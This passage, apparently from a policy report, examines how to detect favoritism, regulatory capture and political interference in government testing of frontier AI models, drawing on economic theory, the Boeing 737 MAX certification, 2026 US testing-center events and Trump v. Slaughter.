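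The definition can work for partners if officials first state which features they are comparing. Given the order's aims, these would probably include how much critical infrastructure an organization protects and how well it can keep a powerful model out of the wrong hands. Ties to a hostile government would matter too. If officials were right that the South Korean telecommunications company was linked to China, they had a good reason to treat it differently. News accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said the link had no basis. A written standard for foreign ties would at least have let both sides argue about the same facts.

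The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly grant early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. The two committees do the same kind of work and have similar security needs, so this would be clear favoritism. But outsiders could identify it only if they learned who had applied and who had received access.

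### Ways to detect favoritism

In a matched comparison, researchers find two models that pose similar risks and check whether officials treated them alike. They should choose which features to match before they look at the decisions, so that they can't pick the ones that support their suspicions. For frontier models, these features would include measured capabilities, the strength of the safeguards, the number of users and whether the developer can withdraw the model. Few pairs will match on all of them, so adding a third model could help. One candidate is xAI's Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk said in July 2026 would soon be public, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). To use it for comparison, researchers would need to know how capable it was and how thoroughly officials reviewed it.

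Blind re-scoring tests whether evaluators read the same evidence differently when they know who made a model. An auditor removes the names from completed test records and asks a second group of experts to rate the seriousness of each finding. If the original ratings were consistently milder than the blind ones for politically connected developers, but not for others, the developer's identity probably influenced the original ratings. This works even with few models, because one evaluation can contain hundreds of findings.

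The experts in a blind review might still recognize a model by its writing style. They also need all the information relevant to risk. In the Fable 5 case, an auditor could show them the answers from Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 without names, but would have to tell them each model's general hacking ability, since the dispute depends partly on that. Blind re-scoring can't detect favoritism in designation or depth of testing, because there are no results to re-score from tests that nobody ran.

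A third method compares the harm that models cause after officials clear them. The economist Gary Becker proposed a similar test for lending. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers it accepts should default less often than its other borrowers. Likewise, if testers are lenient toward connected developers, those developers' cleared models should cause more harm than other cleared models.

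This test can mislead even when officials apply one standard to everyone. Suppose they clear every model with less than a 20 percent chance of causing a serious incident. Half of the connected developers' cleared models have a 2 percent chance and half have an 18 percent chance, for an average of 10 percent. All the other developers' cleared models have a 2 percent chance. The connected developers' models are then five times as likely, on average, to cause a serious incident, despite the same cutoff. Popular models may also cause more incidents because more people use them. Models that officials keep off the market have no record of public use.

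### Why statistics cannot do the job alone

Counting how often testers flag each group's models seems simpler, but there are too few frontier models for this to work well. Suppose testers flag 20 percent of connected developers' models and 40 percent of other developers' models. Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference, and detects a real difference of the expected size 80 percent of the time. The second figure is called the test's power. With p₁ and p₂ as the two flag rates and p̄ as their average, the standard approximation for the number of models needed in each group is:

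n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 20 and 40 percent, n is about 82, or 164 models in total. Smaller differences require far more.

| Flag rate for connected developers | Flag rate for other developers | Models needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 294 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 20% | 60% | 23 |
| 20% | 80% | 10 |

The US center had done 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, far fewer than the 164 needed. With ten models in each group, researchers would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference between rates of 20 and 40 percent.

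Running more attempts on each model would measure its abilities more precisely but would not add decisions by officials. Counting GPT-5.6's three versions as separate cases would not help much either, because officials reviewed them together. Researchers could combine several years of data, but political connections change over that time, as Musk's relationship with Trump did. Even a clear difference in flag rates might reflect a real difference in the models' safety.

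A government could favor a few developers for a whole presidential term without leaving a pattern that statisticians could distinguish from chance. To prevent this, officials need to set the procedure, including the tests, the number of attempts, the time allowed for repairs and the scale for judging a flaw, before they know whose model it will affect.

Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft such a scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government would need to set or approve the final version. With a fixed procedure, an auditor could check whether officials had followed the rules in a single review, without waiting for 163 more reviews.

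## Regulatory capture: when a tester comes to serve the industry it tests

A fixed procedure can stop officials from favoring one developer over another, but it may still be too lenient toward all of them. Regulatory capture is a lasting shift in a regulator's conduct away from the public interest and toward the interests of the industry it oversees. It develops over many decisions and can help every company in the industry equally, whereas favoritism can occur in a single decision and usually helps one company at its rivals' expense.

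Capture also differs from politicization, in which the government in power steers a tester's findings or priorities. A captured tester might quietly resist a president who wanted stricter tests, while a politicized one would do what the president wanted, whether that meant being lenient or harsh.

Most methods for detecting favoritism compare developers with one another, so they can miss capture. If testers excused minor jailbreaks in every developer's models, a matched comparison would show equal treatment.

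### From Stigler to a standard of proof

Economists usually trace the theory of regulatory capture to Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He thought an industry with political power would rather control who enters its market than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture."

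In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) used a mathematical model to show how an agency that answers to Congress could serve a company without Congress noticing. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, and it profits if they are low and Congress doesn't find out. The agency investigates and sometimes learns the truth. It can hide evidence but can't invent any, so when it learns the truth, it can either report it or pretend that it found nothing.

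The model describes AI testing rather well if we replace low costs with a dangerous ability. A captured tester doesn't have to falsify a score, because it can just say that it looked and found no evidence of danger.

Let A be what the company gains from the agency's silence, and let 1 + λ be what the company must spend to give the agency a benefit worth $1. The number λ is large when bribery is a crime and favors have to be indirect. The most that the company can offer is then:

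A / (1 + λ)

Suppose that hiding a finding is worth $200 million to a developer, and that the developer must spend $20 to give the testers one dollar of benefit. It could still offer them benefits worth $10 million, which is the US testing center's budget for a year. Congress would have to make honest reporting worth at least that much to the agency.

Congress can reward the agency for reporting what it finds, or make it harder for the company to reward officials by restricting the jobs they may take after they leave. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best response is to reduce the company's stake in the decision. In AI testing, the government could respond to an adverse finding with a short delay for repairs instead of a ban. The testers would be under less pressure, but the government would be less able to keep a dangerous model off the market.

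The strictest definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In their account, regulation is captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

- give an account of the public interest that others could dispute and show to be wrong
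- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry deliberately pursued the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

A motive for capture doesn't prove that capture happened, and neither does a benefit to the industry, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal" in practice, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have often cited it as proof of capture.

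The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding." Carpenter and Moss concede that there is no firm proof of the industry's intent and action even in their best American example, the board that once controlled entry to the airline industry.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if the regulation's benefit still exceeds its cost plus the loss from capture, and strong if the benefit is smaller than that total. If AI testing prevented $100 million of harm and cost $30 million, capture that wasted $40 million of the benefit would be weak, and the testing would still be worth having. Strong capture would require a loss of more than $70 million, perhaps because hospitals and banks relied on worthless clearances and trusted dangerous models.

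Stigler worried about companies that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think another kind of capture is now more common. In this kind, which they call corrosive capture, companies get regulators to weaken rules or enforce them less.

### Favors, jobs and the revolving door

Laffont and Tirole write that bribes are rare and that the hope of a later job in the industry is a more common influence. Companies can also befriend officials, contribute to the campaigns of politicians who oversee the agency, or avoid criticizing it in public.

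AI developers can offer something more useful, the means to do the testing, as Anthropic did after the dispute over Fable 5. Such help can be entirely proper, but a tester that builds its program around a developer's computers and engineers has a lot to lose if the developer cuts back that help. Managers may then start to avoid findings that would anger the company, even if it never asks them to, and new staff learn from them which findings cause trouble.

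Unlike bribes, jobs are visible to everyone. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that an official has little reason to trust a company's secret promise of a reward. But when a company openly hires a friendly regulator, that regulator's successors see that it rewards accommodating officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in 2025 and later joined Anthropic. There is no evidence that she treated the company leniently, but current testers can see that such moves are possible.

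Research on this "revolving door" between regulators and industry is mixed. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who left for private law firms were generally more aggressive, apparently because a hard-fought case advertised their skill. They would have been gentler if they had been trying to please future employers. The researchers also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

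Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and showed much of the same leniency to other potential employers. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them less.

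The difference probably depends on what a future employer values. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who can win a fraud case, while a firm seeking patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. AI testing includes both kinds of work. An evaluator who discovers an ingenious jailbreak demonstrates skill to any developer's security team, but a manager who publishes that jailbreak, or decides that it should delay a release, creates a problem for the developer. Job prospects could therefore encourage testers to find flaws but discourage them from making those flaws public.

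### Borrowed information and shared assumptions

A regulator can also serve a company without receiving any favor. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017) models a regulator that finds accurate information about a company expensive to produce, while the company offers a less accurate version for free. The regulator saves the expense by passing the company's version on to its superiors. This benefits both the regulator and the company but misleads the superiors.

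This could easily happen in AI testing. A small team might get a model for two weeks, along with the developer's own test results. The team checks a few of those results, spends its remaining time on weaknesses the developer has suggested, and repeats the unchecked results in its report. A minister who reads the report may then mistake the developer's results for independent findings. In the earlier invented example, a clean result from an honest and able tester left a 1.2 percent chance that the model was dangerous. If the tester only passed on the results of developer tests that caught 60 percent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, the chance would be 4.5 percent.

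*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues say that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. They also see a risk in the recent practice of embedding evaluators inside companies.

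The third route is cultural. James Kwak, a law professor who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, uses the term "cultural capture" for what happens when regulators adopt an industry's worldview while sincerely believing they are serving the public. Many evaluators once worked at the companies they test, and those companies' researchers have high status in the field. An evaluator who calls a flaw serious when those researchers consider it trivial risks looking naive. After enough of these disagreements, the evaluator may adopt the industry's idea of acceptable risk without noticing.

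Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if companies had deliberately brought it about for their own benefit. That rule is sensible for accusing someone, but it is less useful to an outsider deciding whether to believe a clean result, because excessive leniency makes the result less reliable even if no one intended it.

### What AI policy experts have reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the main study of capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways that companies influence policy and asked what they would add and which ways mattered most.

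| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy, though many were concerned about its influence. They mostly feared rules that were too weak, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers against new competitors. They also had trouble defining the public interest, which is the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Asked what AI regulation should achieve for the public, they named 14 different goals.

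The numbers reflect what experts noticed, and the list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also asked about AI policy as a whole, at a time when state evaluators were only a few months old. Agenda-setting is still relevant to testing because, according to interviewees, companies can set default standards and measurements. A tester that adopts the industry's benchmarks may apply them strictly and still miss the risks they leave out.

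In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They consider the situation an emergency but state that their study does not measure how much capture has occurred. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an article about lobbying is a reason to investigate further.

The US testing center has moved closer to industry. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, recalls that the Commerce Department's first workshop for the original institute, in November 2023, included a proposal for a working group on society and technology. The department later turned it into one on safety and security. The original institute's mission had included work with academics and civil society, but after the 2025 reorganization the center became the industry's main point of contact.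 Oduro describes the change to the working group as an early sign of this shift toward industry. That change happened under President Biden, so the shift can't be due only to the Trump administration's friendliness toward developers.

People may also worry too much about AI companies in particular. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media could also try to capture an AI regulator to protect their own work. The argument is more plausible for a regulator that decides where people may use AI than for a small team that tests whether a model can break into computer networks.

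### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, a tester came to depend heavily on the company it tested. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it, and it has long delegated much of that work. Selected Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. This let the FAA use the people who knew the aircraft best. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

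The plane had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

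Boeing also had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about this test and that none of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

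The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

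Much of this was concealment rather than capture. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a deceived regulator isn't choosing to serve the company. Better evidence of capture is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. The House committee described one such case, about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. But Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more, so the pressure didn't come only from industry.

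AI testers also face late changes, since a developer may strengthen a model after the evaluation. American and British testers are more dependent on industry than the FAA was, because they rely on voluntary access and have no general power to refuse a release. Their advantage is that they can run their own attacks on a model instead of approving a company's paperwork, so they can discover things the developer never disclosed.

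### Who shaped the 2026 US framework

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury and the security agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers," according to the text published by the White House. Just Security points out that this part of the order mentions no other outside group, so consumer groups, independent researchers, and the hospitals and banks that might need protection had no stated role in the design.

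On May 19, before the president signed the order, the White House's cyber office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a developer of open models, on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The final order cut the time agencies had to examine a model from 90 days to 30, which NOTUS called the biggest change from the original plan. The Next Web described the 90-day testing as mandatory, although Reuters had reported in May that the framework would be voluntary.

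The shorter review is the best evidence of industry influence. Industry representatives had objected to a longer one, and Just Security cites reports that shortening the review was critical to overcoming the industry's skepticism. This comes close to meeting the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The first part is harder to meet, because a 90-day delay might also have kept useful security tools from defenders. The administration also had its own reasons for wanting light regulation, and a single concession doesn't establish a repeated pattern.

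It is less clear how much the companies contributed to the framework itself. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House meeting on August 4. A White House official said the framework was already complete, but Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had come to review a "current draft," which they might still have been able to change. At least one reported provision is inconvenient for them. Axios reported that their employees would have only limited access to the model during a review.

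Accounts of who attended also differ. Fortune's sources mentioned various smaller companies alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says the White House largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and more than two dozen organizations later asked it to publish the framework.

Excluded companies could lose business even though nobody has banned their products. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved." That preference would be a mild version of the entry barrier Stigler described. Exclusion could also help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

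Just Security argues more broadly that large developers might like such an arrangement. The order doesn't say how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else, so officials and developers could jointly control who gets the most advanced technology, possibly indefinitely. The developers would gain the government's endorsement, and officials would gain influence over an important market. Companies with good access to the White House can expect to do well when officials have this much discretion.

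The argument explains the incentives well, but it is hard to test. Just Security says that making the process mandatory would only lock in the same advantages, so large companies would come out ahead under either system. Officials' discretion is also risky for these companies. Anthropic was among those briefed in May, and in June officials forced it to withdraw its two best models.

### Telling capture from cooperation

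Small testers also need close contact with developers to learn about their models. Without it, evaluators would have to use the public version of a model and guess how its safeguards work. OpenAI and American testers, for example, worked together to uncover flaws that OpenAI's own engineers had misjudged. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, particularly because it gives regulators technical expertise.

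In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter summarize a more general version of this point by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. When an industry is very complex, even a regulator devoted to the public interest may need information from the industry, and the regulator's decisions may then appear to favor it. The public could still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated. Evidence that testers and developers work closely together therefore can't establish capture, so an outsider has to look at what the testers do with the developer's help.

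| What an outsider might see | It suggests cooperation if | It suggests capture if |
|---|---|---|
| Testers use the developer's results | They repeat a sample and report any differences | They present the results as their own without checking |
| A report becomes milder after the developer reads a draft | The test logs confirm each correction | A finding disappears although the logs support it |
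| Managers overrule their specialists | They give technical reasons that other experts can examine | They do so after companies complain, without new evidence |
| The tester relaxes its standards | Better safeguards have reduced the risk | Companies pressed for the change and the risk is the same |

Counting the changes to draft reports would be a misleading way to check for capture. Even if 18 of 20 changes made a developer's models look safer, the exchange could have been honest, because a developer that reads a draft will look hard for mistakes that hurt it and may ignore those that help it. To tell whether the changes were justified, an auditor would have to compare each one with the test logs. This comparison would also catch the dishonesty that Laffont and Tirole describe, in which an agency has evidence but reports that it found nothing.

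Because capture can benefit all developers equally, an auditor also needs an outside comparison. For example, a tester with no ties to the industry could examine a sample of the same models. If the state evaluator were consistently milder across several companies, and differences in access or skill couldn't explain it, capture would become a serious possibility. Emails or meeting records might then show whether the companies had sought the leniency.

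Timing can help separate capture from politicization. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the US mine-safety agency responded to accidents and found that political appointees measurably affected its actions, beyond the industry's influence, as Moss and Carpenter report. Leniency that continues under presidents with very different policies more likely comes from the industry, while a sudden change after an election more likely comes from the new government. The US testing center's new name, new mission and renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic all followed the change of president in 2025.

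## Independence from the government of the day

A state evaluator needs to be independent of both the developers whose models it tests and the politicians who control its staff and funding, because politicization can distort test results just as capture by developers can. An evaluator can be independent of one group but not the other.

If the president could dismiss a testing agency's director after an unwelcome report, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the agency's findings about the president's friends and opponents. This would be true even if developers had little hold over the agency because it had a legal right to examine every frontier model, employed nobody who owned AI shares and got all its money from taxes. A private testing company usually has the opposite problem, because a developer can stop giving it access but no politician can dismiss its staff.

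A government agency that tests AI models faces what GAO's auditing standards call a structural threat, meaning that its place within the government may keep it from working and reporting objectively. The government is often also the developer's customer, and officials who rely on a model may not want their own government to announce that the model is dangerous.

Some political direction is legitimate, such as deciding that testers should study hacking before chemical weapons, because voters can hold the government responsible for that choice. Voters gain nothing when a minister decides how many attempts one company's model gets at a test, or what testers report about it. But setting priorities can also be a way to avoid findings. A minister who expects an awkward result in biology can tell testers to spend the year on hacking.

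### The American, British and European testers compared

| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; the Commerce Secretary reshaped it within NIST | No statute of its own; part of the science and technology department | A 2024 decision of the European Commission, with powers from the AI Act |
| Who appoints and removes the head | The Commerce Department, reportedly under White House pressure in 2026 | The department, under civil service rules that require appointment on merit | The Commission, under EU staff rules |
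| Budget | $10 million a year | Roughly $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Reporting line | NIST's director and the Commerce Secretary; informally, a White House office | Senior civil servants, then the science and technology secretary | The Commission's digital department, then a commissioner |
| Outside experts | An advisory committee for NIST as a whole | Advisers chosen by the government | A scientific panel required by the AI Act |
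| Conflict rules | Federal ethics law, which allows waivers | The Civil Service Code and rules on later jobs | EU staff rules; panel experts must publish their interests |

None of the three heads has a fixed term set by law. The US center's director does not need Senate confirmation, but NIST's director does, as Axios (2025) noted when that post was vacant. NIST's director is also an under secretary of Commerce, according to the Commerce Department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, and so belongs to the administration's political leadership.

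The American center's budget would limit its work even if it were fully independent. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit of one developer would cost at least $1 million, so the center's entire budget would pay for at most ten audits, leaving nothing for its other duties.

The conflict-of-interest rules in all three places deal mainly with money and jobs. They can stop evaluators from testing a model while holding the developer's shares, but they offer little protection to evaluators who fear that an unwelcome finding will anger a politician.

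The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis and is the hardest for any one national government to control, because EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the US and promotes Europe's own AI industry, so it could have reasons to treat an American model leniently or harshly. The scientific panel offers some protection, since its experts can alert the office to a serious risk and are forbidden to take instructions from anyone, but the office decides how to respond.

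### Changes at the US center in 2026

The Commerce Department announced the center's 2025 overhaul "under the direction of President Trump," according to slides from NIST (2025). By March 2026 the center had five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries (NIST, 2026). A center that is supposed to promote American AI has a reason to play down the technology's dangers, even if no politician interferes with a test.

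In April the center got a new director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason.

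The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Her sources said it made the switch while Burns was still being onboarded.

The Burns case shows how the two kinds of independence can conflict. Burns had just left Anthropic, and as director he would have been testing his former employer and its rivals, which is a real conflict of interest. Officials could have kept him out of decisions about those companies, but that would have left him little testing to oversee. The case looks more political if officials would have accepted someone who had just left OpenAI. Burns had worked there too, and the reports mention no objection to that.

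His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and did not mention a short stay. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the center still had no permanent leader. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on June 30, was filling in.

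The White House meanwhile became more involved in running the center. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it in about April. They were Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters also relayed a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Republican senator Ted Budd already seemed to regard the two men as in charge in June, when he addressed them a letter objecting to a reported halt in the center's publications and only copied Lutnick (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

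In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. This may be a looser version of the October plan. Informal supervision is harder to check because a suggestion over the phone to delay a test may leave no record, whereas Congress can demand a copy of an order signed by a White House official.

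There is no public evidence that anyone has altered any of the center's findings. This is limited reassurance, because the center has largely stopped publishing and outsiders would be unlikely to notice an altered result.

### The case for closer ties to the White House

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The hasty restriction of Fable 5 gives this explanation some support, because testers in regular contact with the White House might have helped officials choose a more proportionate response.

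Others argue that being near the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. That could make its results more influential and also more credible, since a large enough gain in skill could make up for some loss of independence, as in the earlier invented example. But the White House can ask for a bigger budget without supervising the center's staff, and in November the budget was still $10 million.

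The coordination argument is a good reason to send test results to the White House quickly, but a much weaker reason for White House officials to manage the testers. The testers could brief Kratsios and Cairncross every day while answering to someone else for how they run tests and what they conclude.

### Britain's changing mandate

British ministers have changed their AI testing body's priorities without dismissing anyone. When Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, he said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the US in declining to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, so some critics suspected that the government wanted to please Washington.

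Kyle announced the change publicly, and choosing priorities is part of a minister's job. But the change means that if the institute publishes nothing about bias in a model, outsiders should not treat that as evidence that the model is unbiased.

Ministers did not need a vote in Parliament to change the institute's purpose, because no statute had set it, and they could close the institute the same way. Kyle said in November 2024 that planned legislation would make the institute an arm's-length body, which would have given its staff some independence from ministers, but the institute still has no statute.

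Its main protection is Britain's permanent civil service. A 2010 law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, so a new minister can't simply give the director's job to a political ally. This protects the staff better than it protects their work, since ministers can still cut the budget or change the priorities.

Britain has a stronger model in official statistics. A 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament instead of a minister and oversees the Office for National Statistics. A similar law could let ministers propose topics for AI testing while keeping them away from the results. Independence from ministers would not guarantee good work, however. The statistics office has had serious trouble with its main employment survey because too few people respond.

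### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves possible

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has made it much harder to defend the obvious American remedy, a law that lets the president dismiss the head of the testing center only for serious misconduct. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," but Trump fired her in March 2025 without alleging any of these.

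On June 29, 2026, the court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had upheld the protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

The majority also argued that officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. That concern applies to AI testing because a director whom the president couldn't remove would still depend on lawmakers for money, and the AI industry spent heavily on congressional races in 2026.

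The court treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception to the ruling because it resembles the early national banks, but no AI tester could claim a similar history. A more promising exception is for offices that hold no executive power. The court contrasted the power to sue on the government's behalf with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may only help Congress legislate. It did not define where executive power ends. But it said that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

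A tester that only examined models and reported to Congress would therefore have the best chance of keeping a director whom the president can't dismiss. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of the legislative branch, already has such a head, who serves a 15-year term. Congress could create a similar body for AI or give GAO its own technical team.

Independence from developers now conflicts with independence from the government of the day. A tester that could compel developers to hand over their models would depend less on their goodwill. But it would also look more like an agency that enforces the law against private parties, and the president must be free to dismiss the head of such an agency.

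Congress could try to divide the work between an executive agency that orders developers to provide models and a body answering to Congress that runs the tests and reports the results. The agency could still protect a friendly developer by never ordering it to provide anything, so the law would also have to specify which models the agency must request.

### Other protections

Congress could give the center's director a fixed term, as long as the president could end it early. The Supreme Court cited James Madison's 1789 plan for a Treasury official who would serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President." A fixed term would make a dismissal more conspicuous, though it would not prevent one. In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau reported weak job growth. She had more than two years left in a four-year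 term, so her departure was clearly not a routine change of staff.

Madison wanted his official to need the Senate's consent for each new term. A single term would suit a head of AI testing better, because a director who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it.

A protected budget would help against a hostile Congress, but a director could still decline to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's annual budget. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, declined to request the next installment.

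Duties written into law are probably more useful after *Slaughter*, because they stay in force when the director changes. Congress could require the center to run certain tests, keep the records and send the results to named committees by a deadline. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. A director who skipped a required test would be breaking the law, and could not call it a change of priorities. However, a judge might find that no one has the right to sue, and even if someone does, enforcing the duty might take years.

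Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal departments, can read drafts and messages that outsiders never see. The Commerce Department's inspector general has already investigated political pressure on technical staff. In September 2019, Trump said Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters contradicted him. NOAA, the department's weather and ocean agency, then issued an unsigned statement criticizing the forecasters. The inspector general found that senior officials had arranged the statement after a request from the White House.

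Such an investigation can deter interference, but it usually comes too late to correct a result before the model is released. Inspectors general also have little job security. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

A bipartisan board would also be vulnerable, since the president could now dismiss the members from the other party. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reported that Trump had fired the entire National Science Board, even though a statute requires the board to exist.

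Congress can still regulate how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote. On a five-member board with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other party.

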